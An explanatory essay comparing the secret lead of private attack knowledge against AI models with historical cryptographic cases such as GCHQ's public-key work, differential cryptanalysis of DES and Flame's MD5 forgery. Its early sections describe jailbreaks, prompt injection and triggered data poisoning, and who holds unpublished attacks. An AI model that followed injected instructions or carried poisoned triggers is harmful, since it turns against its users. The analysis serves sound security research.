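# Estimating how far private knowledge of attacks on AI models runs ahead of published research

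## What private attack knowledge is and how a lead can be measured

Developers of AI models, such as chatbots and coding agents, train them to refuse certain requests (help with building a weapon, for instance) and to follow their users' instructions rather than a stranger's. Both kinds of training can fail under deliberate manipulation. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study these failures and publish much of their work in open papers. Some working attacks are known only to whoever found them, such as a company's security staff, a government agency or a criminal gang. Private attack knowledge is a working method of making a system misbehave that its holder has not published.

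Cryptographers have long asked how far private knowledge of attacks runs ahead of open research. A cipher is a step-by-step procedure for making a readable message unreadable, usually with a secret number or string called the key. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and related schemes, for example by reading messages without the key. Governments that break a cipher have good reason to keep quiet, because an opponent who finds out will switch to another. In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2008) recalled how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s speculated about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Some thought it was "a bit ahead" of them, and others thought it could demolish every public cipher.

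In both AI and cryptography, people trust some defences that have not been proved secure, so a secret discovery can defeat a defence that looks sound to everyone else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no formal proofs of security. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new discovery can undo them. The taxonomy contrasts this with cryptography, where it says proofs are common. Some cryptographic schemes do have them, but the standard ciphers that protect most stored data do not. People trust those ciphers because years of open cryptanalysis have failed to break them.

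### The main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who test AI safeguards, report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that universal jailbreaks have been found in even the most advanced models.

Prompt injection works on AI agents, models that can act by sending email or running code. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and these turn it against its user's wishes. As Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, draw the line, a jailbreak is an attack on the model's own safety training, while an injection exploits the model's failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. (They also count text that a user types to override an application's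 rules, which they call direct injection.)

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves, often only when a chosen trigger appears. Much of that data comes from the public web, where an outsider can place poisoned content, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). A model's size offers little protection. In the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), poisoning a model of 13 billion parameters took almost the same number of planted examples as poisoning one of 600 million, even though the larger model had trained on far more clean data.

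Adversarial inputs are images, sounds or texts that someone has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads them. For example, a model may read an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2014, and says that an input that fools one model often fools others. This helps an attacker keep an input secret, because they can develop it on a private model and use it only once, on a different model.

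### Who holds the knowledge

A model's developer is the most obvious holder of private attack knowledge. Its red team (people or programs that attack a system with the owner's consent to find weaknesses) constantly produces attacks, and outsiders send in more. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for certain jailbreaks under confidentiality agreements. Contracted testers also know of attacks they found before a model's release; FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, does such work for several developers. Security companies collect attacks too. Damianakis and Psounis note that Lakera, which runs a public game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, has kept its raw logs of more than 40 million submissions private.

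Government bodies include testing institutes, which exist to improve defences, and intelligence agencies, which may prefer to use an attack. Among criminal and violent groups, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The remaining holders are independent researchers, whose knowledge sometimes stays private against their will. For example, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

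Who holds an attack matters as much as how long they have held it. A developer with a private jailbreak can usually block it, so its head start makes outsiders safer. If a criminal group or hostile state has the same jailbreak for the same length of time, nobody is fixing the weakness. But a developer cannot always fix the weaknesses it knows about. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that prompt injection is a problem to contain rather than solve. A lead may also protect one developer's users but leave another's exposed, because the confidentiality agreements do not clearly let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

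### Lead time, hidden share and practical advantage

People who ask how far ahead the NSA was, or an AI company is now, may mean any of three quantities.

Lead time is the time between a private discovery and the first open publication of the same thing:

lead time = date of first open publication − date of private discovery

If a laboratory finds an attack in March 2024 and a university group publishes it in September 2025, the laboratory's lead is 18 months. If the university group had published it before March 2024, the laboratory would have had no lead.

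Hidden share is the fraction of all working attacks that no public source describes. It measures the breadth of a lead, which can vary independently of its length in time. For example, a holder may be ten years ahead on one attack while open papers cover all the rest, or a month ahead on nearly every attack.

Practical advantage is what the holder can do that others cannot, and it can't be inferred from the other two. Two holders could have equally old secrets that differ greatly in value, because some attacks weaken the abilities the attacker wants to use. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and measured how well the jailbroken models still answered difficult questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger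 Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Some elaborate jailbreaks got past Anthropic's filters at least half the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third, while the best got past them in 92–100% of attempts and reduced it by less than 5%.

The advantage a secret jailbreak gives also depends on what others can do with public techniques. Research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Against those two models, a secret jailbreak would have added little to what any patient person could do using the published literature.

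An agency can have a practical advantage without any lead in knowledge. Blaze describes a partly censored NSA paper from 1989, written as a dialogue between a "liberal" and a "conservative" view on sharing cryptologic technology with other countries. Both sides accepted that public expertise was growing fast. The conservative side based its case on the gap between what outsiders knew in theory and what they deployed. It did not rely on the agency's better mathematics, an advantage it seemed to regard as shrinking. An agency in that position could keep reading messages long after the relevant theory was published.

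### Techniques and instances

Lead time and hidden share both depend on what counts as one attack. An attack can mean a technique, which is a general method, or an instance, which is one working prompt, input or exploit. The number of instances can grow without any new idea. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) applied every tactic in its pool to each of 28,000 simple requests, so a pool of ten tactics would produce 280,000 prompts.

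A large private collection of attacks does not necessarily put its owner ahead of published research. Suppose a testing company collects 1,000 prompts that jailbreak a certain chatbot and publishes none of them. All 1,000 work by casting the model in a fictional role, a technique that open papers described years before. Outsiders have published another 50 working prompts for the same chatbot, which also use role-play. The company's unpublished prompts make up 95% of the total (1,000 of 1,050), but they use no unpublished technique, so the company has no lead. If the developer then trains the model to resist role-play in general, most of the 1,000 will probably stop working at once. A rival with a single private prompt, built on a technique nobody has described, does have a lead, and the same training might not block that prompt.

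*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and published the list. They released 95 of the successful attack texts, or about 1%. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones (models anyone can download), and the British and American government testing institutes received all the attacks. The developers and institutes therefore have a lead over the public on nearly all the individual attacks, but not on the listed strategies.

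Such a lead can still be useful. The 95 released attacks had all worked against Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, but not against any closed model. The attacks held back included the 44 in the organisers' test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. Those 44 succeeded against every other model in 44–81% of trials. The boundary between a technique and an instance is also not sharp. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so it falls somewhere between a single prompt and a general method.

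For most purposes, it is better to count techniques than instances. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a text of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) can take about 10^250 forms. Only a tiny fraction would work as attacks, but that is still too many to publish, so the hidden share of instances will be close to 100% for any model with a weakness. That makes it a poor measure of anyone's skill. Techniques, however, are few enough to list. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from public datasets, and they describe the methods behind such attacks with 34 techniques in six classes. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups jailbreak techniques into seven families.

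These lists of techniques may be incomplete. Damianakis and Psounis began by asking how a model turns the text it reads into behaviour and used documented attacks as only one of their guides. They call the coverage of their six classes a hypothesis rather than a guarantee. *Guarding the Guardrails* bases its seven jailbreak families on earlier classifications and on attacks from a red-teaming challenge, and both sources could lack a method that only one agency uses. The competition's organisers derived their 27 strategies by grouping the attempts and then assigned the same attempts back to the groups, so they could easily have put a new technique in the nearest familiar category.

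Ordinary software offers some evidence from attacks that were meant to stay secret. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) examined the 58 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2021. Only two stood out as novel, and the rest followed bug patterns and methods from public research. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counts 17 of 41 zero-days in 2022 as variants of previously reported flaws. This suggests that attackers with real secrets are ahead mostly in knowing specific flaws rather than new techniques. However, the evidence covers only attacks that defenders caught, and unfamiliar techniques are presumably harder to catch.

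### Why a lead is hard to date

Calculating lead time requires the date of private discovery and the date of publication. Anyone can look up the publication date, but the discovery date becomes known only if the holder discloses it, someone leaks it or it turns up in an archive. Holders rarely have a reason to disclose it before outsiders have caught up. A lead can therefore be measured only after it ends, and any collection of measured leads omits those that are still secret.

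This omission makes the average lead look shorter than it is, because long leads are the most likely to be still running. Suppose a secret laboratory makes two discoveries a year for 25 years, and outsiders match one of each pair after two years and the other after 20. An observer who then learns the full history of every lead that has ended will count 23 short leads and five long ones. Those leads average about five years, while the true average is 11.

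Hidden share has the same gap in its denominator. Defenders caught 25 zero-days in use in 2020 and 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of the rise to better detection and more open reporting rather than to more attacks. Twelve of the 58 would probably have gone uncounted if Apple and Google's Android team had not recently begun to mark such flaws in their security notices. Attackers do not report what defenders miss, she concludes, so "we'll never know exactly what proportion" comes to light. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations of AI models may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find, so a clean result is weak evidence that a well-funded holder has no private attacks.

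An AI lead can also end without the attack ever being published openly. A developer may retire or retrain a model, and a private attack that depended on the old version then stops working before anyone else has found it. The holder had an advantage while that version was in service, but even someone with the holder's complete files would have no publication date to put into the formula.

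## Cryptographic discoveries made in secret before they were published

Three secret discoveries in cryptography left enough of a record for outsiders to date at least part of their lead over published research. British government mathematicians worked out public-key encryption before American academics did, and a team at IBM knew a powerful attack on ciphers long before anyone published it. In both cases, insiders eventually disclosed when they had made the discovery. In the third case, researchers found an unpublished attack inside spyware, but outsiders don't know when the spyware's makers devised it.

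### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which meant meeting in advance or trusting a courier. James Ellis worked at CESG, the branch of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ that supplied codes to the government and the military. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he calls managing all these keys "a headache for the armed forces". Like everyone else, he thought it obvious that a recipient needed a secret that an eavesdropper lacked, and that the sender had to share it.

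A wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, dated October 1944, changed Ellis's mind. Its author, whose name Ellis did not know, proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient would know what they had added and could subtract it. The speaker needed no key. Ellis saw that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption, and he wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary enciphered text. He recalls that the question came to him in bed one night and that he proved in only a few minutes that it was possible in theory.

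Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, a secret report of January 1970, sets out the proof by treating every cipher machine as a look-up table. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in a first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x and the message p in a second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z and k in a third table, which gives p. An eavesdropper may have all three tables and sees both x and z, but the entries are in random order, so the only way to find k from x is to search the first table. For a message of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, the search could cover 2^100 entries (about 10^30). Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis stressed that he had shown only that a system was possible in principle.

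In today's terms, x is a public key and k is a private one. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares the arrangement to a padlock. Bob leaves copies of his open padlock at every post office, and anyone can snap one shut on a box addressed to him, but only Bob has the key.

GCHQ then spent almost four years looking for a mathematical method that would make Ellis's idea work. According to lecture slides by Clifford Cocks (2008), the agency's chief mathematician was impressed by Ellis's ingenuity and saw no objection in principle, but could not think of a way to do it. Several studies by mathematicians and engineers between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. Cocks, then a young Cambridge graduate, found the first practical method and wrote it up in a short note on 20 November 1973. It was essentially RSA, the system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts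 Institute of Technology (MIT) described in April 1977.

RSA starts with two prime numbers. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, but 3 and 11 are enough to show the method:

1. The recipient multiplies the primes to get N = 3 × 11 = 33, picks a public exponent e = 3, and publishes both numbers.
2. She works out a private exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Here d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21.
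3. A sender whose message is the number 4 computes 4^3 = 64 and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message.
4. The recipient computes 31^7 = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

To find d, an eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 must first find the 20, which requires knowing the two primes. Anyone can factor 33, but if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor N in a reasonable time.

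Cocks's version used N itself as the public exponent. In this small example it gives the same encrypted message, since 4^33 also leaves a remainder of 31. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) estimated that the legitimate users' work would grow with roughly the square or cube of the number of digits in N, while an eavesdropper's would grow with the fourth root of N, which is about 10^25 for a 100-digit N.

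Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a different method within about two months. In Williamson (1974), *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, the sender and recipient each apply and remove their own encryption in turn, as if two people put separate padlocks on one box and posted it back and forth. He later thought of a simpler method, in which two people agree openly on a base x and a large modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of x^a on division by q, and the other picks b and sends the remainder of x^b. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of x^(ab) and can use it as a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same method in November 1976, except that they required q to be prime.

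Williamson's lead is harder to measure. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) is dated 10 August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper and two months after an earlier one in which they had raised the possibility of public-key encryption. Ellis says that Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it down. Williamson said the delay was partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, as he could not prove that his first method was secure. He added that nobody had such a proof for GCHQ's ordinary ciphers either, but that the lack of one still worried him.

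GCHQ had a lead of several years and made little use of it. Cocks recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency "thought very seriously" about building his system but decided it would cost too much. The system would have needed special-purpose hardware and still been very slow. Williamson estimated in his memo that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key with his method. CIOL's *Secret coding inventors finally win recognition* reports that limits on computing power kept the ideas out of practical use until the 1980s, by which time academics had published all of them.

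GCHQ also missed things that the academics found. Ellis's history includes no method for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman's work with introducing them. No one at GCHQ had anticipated the knapsack system either, a public-key scheme that Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented in 1977, although Ellis notes that its security turned out to be weak. Diffie told the *New York Times* that within an hour of their first meeting, Ellis said to him, "You did much more with this than we did" (December 1997 report, posted on UC Irvine's course page *ICS 54*, 2000).

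The work stayed secret long after outside researchers had caught up. Ellis wrote that cryptographers work in closed communities and customarily reveal old secrets only when there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping them. CESG commissioned his history in 1987, shortly after he retired, but gave it a low classification and kept it inside the organisation. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, the agency also wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA. Hannigan (2016) admitted in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, that the agency was "not instinctively keen to share with academia".

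CESG finally put Ellis's history on its website in December 1997, after Ellis had died. According to the introduction, which Gutmann (1997) copied to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, CESG had become responsible for protecting communications across the whole government and wanted to be more open. It released the history then because Cocks had solved a problem raised at a recent RSA conference and was about to present his solution in public.

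The evidence for the early dates comes mostly from GCHQ, which had a reputation to gain. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) offers some outside support. It passes on a note from the document archive Cryptome that a secret NSA review had cited Ellis, Cocks and Williamson in 1986, so GCHQ did not make up the story for the 1997 disclosure. But the American papers were about ten years old by 1986, so the citation alone can't show who came first. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, although he had more to lose than most.

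If the dates are right, Ellis's idea was about six years and five months ahead of Diffie and Hellman's first paper, and Cocks was three years and four months ahead of RSA. The lead could be longer if another agency made the discoveries before GCHQ. The historian David Kahn told the *New York Times* that he had asked the NSA for documents on the subject, and that a staff member replied that "the guys who did this" did not want interviews. The reply is only a hint of earlier work, and it does not include a date.

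### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

The best-documented case of secret knowledge about breaking ciphers running ahead of published research is differential cryptanalysis, a technique that works against many ciphers. The designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) built the cipher to resist this technique but did not say so.

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited proposals for a cipher to protect unclassified data. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* recounts that none of the first entries met the criteria, and that IBM submitted the winning cipher after a second call in August 1974. The bureau published the complete specification in March 1975 and adopted it as a standard in 1977, but IBM did not publish the reasons for the design. Don Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, explained them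 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994).

DES encrypts a 64-bit block under a 56-bit key. It splits the block into two halves and scrambles them over 16 rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes (substitution boxes), and combines the output with the other half. Both combining steps use XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Each S-box takes in six bits and gives out four, and a fixed permutation then spreads the output bits among the S-boxes of the next round. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES. Without them, the cipher would reduce to simultaneous linear equations that anyone could solve for the key.

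An attacker who tries to follow a single message through the rounds soon gets stuck, because unknown key bits come in at every S-box. In differential cryptanalysis the attacker follows two messages and keeps track only of how they differ:

1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in known places and gets the target machine to encrypt both under its secret key.
2. The key then drops out of the comparison. Suppose the six bits on their way to one S-box are 101100 for the first message and 011000 for the second. Their XOR is 110100, with a 1 wherever they differ. If the key bits are 010101, mixing them in gives 111001 and 001101, and the XOR of those is 110100 again. Any other key bits would give the same result.
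3. The S-box changes the difference in a way the attacker can't be sure of but can bet on. In the first S-box, 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. If their outputs were spread evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would come up for two pairs. In fact only eight come up at all, and one of them, 0010, comes up for eight of the 32 pairs. A bet on 0010 wins a quarter of the time.
4. The predicted output difference feeds into the next round, where the attacker bets again. An S-box is active if the two messages differ in the bits it receives. The chance that a whole chain of predictions comes true is roughly the product of the chances at all the active S-boxes.
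5. The attacker repeats this with a vast number of pairs. If two encrypted messages end up differing exactly as predicted, the chain probably held all the way through. The attacker then has a good idea of the differences inside the last round, which rules out many values for some of the key bits.

IBM's designers made DES resist differential attacks by limiting how well an attacker could predict the differences between two encryptions. They required that, for any input difference to an S-box, no single output difference should occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so a prediction at an active S-box (one whose inputs differ) is right at most a quarter of the time. They also made differences spread. If two inputs to an S-box differ in just one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, and the permutation sends the four output bits from each S-box to six different S-boxes in the next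 round (some bits feed two of them). Coppersmith shows that, with one exception, these rules force an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round. Over 16 rounds, an attacker must make about 26 predictions, and the chance that all of them are right is at most about 1 in 2^51.

The exception is a pattern with three neighbouring active S-boxes in one round and none in the next. The designers could not rule it out, so they arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely as they could. In the best version for an attacker, the three S-boxes behave as needed 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32 of the time, and all three do so together about once in 234 tries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who developed the attack in the open, found ways to skip the first and last rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only 12 rounds. Six of those rounds have active S-boxes, so the full pattern holds about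 once in 234^6, or 2^47.2, tries. Biham and Shamir estimated that they would need the same number of chosen messages, about 1.6 × 10^14, to break the full cipher.

Coppersmith puts the roughly 2^47 messages at more than 10^15 bytes of text, which is correct. Each message is an eight-byte block, so 2^47 messages contain 2^50 bytes, or about 1.13 × 10^15. The more exact count of 2^47.2 messages gives about 1.29 × 10^15 bytes.

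The target machine, which holds the secret key, would have to encrypt all of that text for the attacker. Trying all 2^56 possible keys takes more computation, but the attacker can do it on their own equipment. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke DES this way. The machine it built used about $130,000 worth of custom chips and could find a key in four and a half days on average.

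According to Coppersmith, IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, which its team called the "T attack", by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided that publishing the design criteria for DES would reveal the technique and weaken the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography, so it withheld them. Outsiders knew that the NSA had evaluated DES and recommended changes, and that IBM had altered the S-boxes. Without the design criteria, some suspected that the agency had weakened the S-boxes or planted a trap door, a hidden flaw that would let it read encrypted messages. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work on the final design, said at a public workshop that he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. NIST later concluded that the changes almost certainly made DES stronger.

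Neither account establishes who discovered the technique. Tuchman's remark could mean that the NSA told IBM about it, or that the IBM team came across it while testing early designs. The NSA evidently understood it well enough by the mid-1970s to know what publishing the design criteria would reveal. If the NSA already knew the technique when IBM started work, the secret lead began before 1974.

Outside researchers rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir began work on the method the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES reduced to eight rounds, but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's own papers soon followed. The method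 was therefore published about 16 years after IBM discovered it. Outside researchers took about 14 of those years to rediscover it, and did not publish it for most of the other two.

Coppersmith had helped design DES and acknowledged that he had strong opinions about it. But his claim has support beyond his memory, because the S-boxes had been public since 1975 and anyone could test them against his criteria. Hellman and several colleagues had worked out some of the criteria from the S-boxes as early as 1976, without knowing about the attack that explained them.

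The IBM team was 16 years ahead of published research on differential cryptanalysis, but it apparently did not know about linear cryptanalysis, a related attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith's paper appeared. Linear cryptanalysis needs about a tenth as much text, and it works on whatever the target encrypts, so the attacker does not have to choose the messages. Coppersmith describes a stricter rule for the S-boxes that would have given more protection, but says that as far as he remembers it was not among the design criteria.

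According to NIST, there were also hardly any cryptographers outside military and intelligence organisations in the 1970s, and DES itself gave academics their first serious cipher to study. This probably lengthened the lead that IBM and the NSA had, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GCHQ's leads began in the same years and lasted only between a few months and six and a half years. Diffie and Hellman were looking for a way to do without shared keys, a problem that was easy to state in public, whereas nobody outside had been told that there was a general attack on ciphers to look for.

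### The MD5 attack in Flame

In May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, advanced spyware aimed at computers in the Middle East. Fillinger (2013) explains in *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* that once Flame had infected one Windows computer, it could spread to others on the same local network by posing as a security update from Microsoft. Windows accepts updates only if they carry a valid digital signature, so Flame's makers had to forge one.

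They did it by attacking MD5, a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The signer signs the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If two files have the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two quite different files, one harmless and one harmful, and calculates extra data for each until their fingerprints match. A signature on the harmless file is then also valid for the harmful one.

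A method for doing this had been public since June 2009. It was a chosen-prefix attack on MD5, which Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), had used in 2008 to break the security of https, the protocol for secure websites. According to CWI, Stevens first assumed that Flame's makers had used his attack, but when he examined the forged signature with forensic software he had written, he found that they had used an unknown variant. He said its design "required world-class cryptanalysis".

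Stevens could tell the methods apart because attacks on MD5, like differential cryptanalysis, steer a difference between two inputs through a series of steps, and different methods leave different traces. Fillinger and Stevens (2016), in *Reverse-Engineering of the Cryptanalytic Attack Used in the Flame Super-Malware*, reconstructed the family of paths that Flame's makers had used in each of four blocks of data and proved a lower bound on the computation the attack required. They knew of no earlier case of anyone reverse-engineering a secret attack used in the real world.

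The reconstruction suggests that Flame's makers were not far ahead in every respect. They used tunnels, which are shortcuts that speed up the search for a collision, but did not get as much speed from them as they could have. Stevens suggested that they had used the tunnels they found without trying to improve them. Fillinger's thesis showed that this did not fit the evidence and offered another explanation, but he could not test it conclusively with only one forged file.

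Flame therefore gives no usable estimate of lead time. Outsiders learned of the variant in 2012 but don't know when its makers devised it. If they devised it before 2008, they could forge signatures this way before public researchers could. If they devised it later, they had only found another way to do something already described in the open literature. In either case, an organisation that had stopped accepting MD5 signatures after Stevens's public attack would have been safe from Flame's forgery. In 2012, the gap between public knowledge and the software Microsoft's customers were running mattered more than any gap between secret and open research.

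The case is also unusual because the makers risked exposing their secret by using it. Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, could not think of another example, outside espionage and war, of unpublished cryptanalysis in a working attack. He took this as further evidence that a large state was responsible, but said he would have expected intelligence agencies to be "very reluctant" to expose a new technique by building it into malware. If agencies usually are that reluctant, the attacks found in captured malware are the ones their owners were willing to lose, and we can learn little from them about the best ones still secret.

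### Dates and lead times

The lead times below run from the earliest secret date that a document or an insider supports to the first open publication. The last column shows when the public learned of the secret work, which for GCHQ was about two decades after the lead ended. For Williamson's key exchange, the shorter figure uses the date of his memo, and the longer one is an upper limit because he thought of the method sometime after his first paper, dated January 1974.

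| Discovery | Known in secret | First open publication | Lead time | Secret work became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret (Ellis, GCHQ) | January 1970 | June 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 |
| RSA (Cocks, GCHQ) | November 1973 | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 4 months | December 1997 |
| Key exchange (Williamson, GCHQ) | Between January 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 3 months to 2 years 10 months | December 1997 |
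| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | 1974 or earlier | 1990, Murphy, then Biham and Shamir | About 16 years or more | 1994 |
| Flame's variant of the MD5 attack (makers unknown) | Unknown, no later than May 2012 | 2012, Stevens; a comparable attack was public by June 2009 | Unknown, possibly none in practical ability | 2012 |

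## Cases where the secret lead was short, partial or absent

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years, but other evidence suggests that such long leads are unusual. In the 1990s, outside researchers found mistakes in some of the NSA designs they examined. People who worked at the agency or watched it closely have also estimated its lead. In the best-dated case, Google announced in March 2026 that it had a secret attack on a widely used kind of encryption, and an outsider matched it 63 days later.

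### Designs that outsiders could test

The NSA designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which NIST published as a federal standard in 1993. Two years later NIST replaced it with SHA-1, which adds a one-bit rotation to the step that expands each block of data. The NSA said the change fixed a weakness but did not say what the weakness was. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that works on the original function but not on SHA-1. It finds collisions in about 2^61 steps, where trial and error takes about 2^80.

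The NSA presumably did not know about the weakness when it released SHA, so the agency must have found it between 1993 and 1995, three to five years before it appeared in published research. Blaze still counts the early problems with SHA among the agency's blunders, because the NSA had let a flawed function become a national standard.

The NSA had no lead with the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the government recover the key. Each call began with a block of data that contained the key in a form only the government could read, plus a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the checksum was right. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The two parties could then talk in secret, because the government would find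 a meaningless block instead of the key. The cipher itself was sound, so the NSA's skill with ciphers evidently did not extend to the procedures around them.

That cipher, Skipjack, is harder to interpret. The NSA kept it classified until 1998. Soon after its release, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. The attack, a variant of differential cryptanalysis, used differences that can never occur, so the attacker could discard any key that would produce one. Nobody has published an attack on all 32 rounds that is much faster than trying every key.

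Blaze thinks this narrow but apparently solid margin points to remarkably sophisticated design tools. If the NSA knew of the attack and calculated exactly how many rounds would stop it, the agency was about a decade ahead of published research. But it may have chosen 32 rounds for other reasons and been lucky, and the public record doesn't settle which happened.

The designers of DES had a long lead on differential cryptanalysis but apparently none on linear cryptanalysis, which Matsui published in 1993. He looked for biases in the S-boxes. In a perfectly balanced S-box, any one input bit would match the XOR of the four output bits for 32 of the 64 possible inputs. One input bit of DES's fifth S-box matches for only 12.

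An attacker can link such biases from round to round to find a relationship between certain bits of the message, the encrypted message and the key that holds slightly more or less than half the time. With enough messages, the attacker can tell whether it holds more or less than half the time, and so learn something about the key. Matsui's attack on the full cipher used about 2^43 messages, and in 1994 he carried it out on 12 workstations in 50 days.

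It is simpler to suppose that the NSA did not know about linear cryptanalysis when it evaluated DES than that it knowingly approved a cipher that could have been stronger. The NSA had a possible motive to approve a weaker cipher, since its job includes reading encrypted messages. But the attack needs 2^43 messages of eight bytes each, or about 70 terabytes, which no eavesdropper in the 1970s could have collected.

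### What insiders and close observers estimated

The 1989 NSA paper suggested that the agency's mathematical lead was shrinking. It is good evidence because it was written for colleagues, so there was little reason to reassure or impress the public. Blaze suspected that the NSA still had a large advantage in areas with few civilian researchers, such as decoding unknown radio signals, but he thought the open research community had probably become a serious competitor in cryptography.

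Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA, said at a conference in 2010 that the agency was still ahead in cryptography, but only by "a handful of years". Pickens, relaying a Network World report in *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, writes that Snow described a huge gap in the 1980s and said the agency had been losing ground for 20 years. Snow added that the agency had one lasting advantage, because its staff could read everything academics published and published nothing themselves.

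Shamir, who was on the same panel, objected that the NSA had declassified the titles of papers in its technical journals up to 1983, and none mentioned public-key encryption. He took this as proof that the agency had been behind. Snow replied that people who develop an idea separately may call it something else. This had happened at GCHQ, where Ellis, Cocks and Williamson called their work "non-secret encryption", so a search of their titles for "public key" would have found nothing. Snow's own estimate is harder to check, because he gave no example of a technique that only the NSA still had. As a former official, he may well have wanted to make the agency look good.

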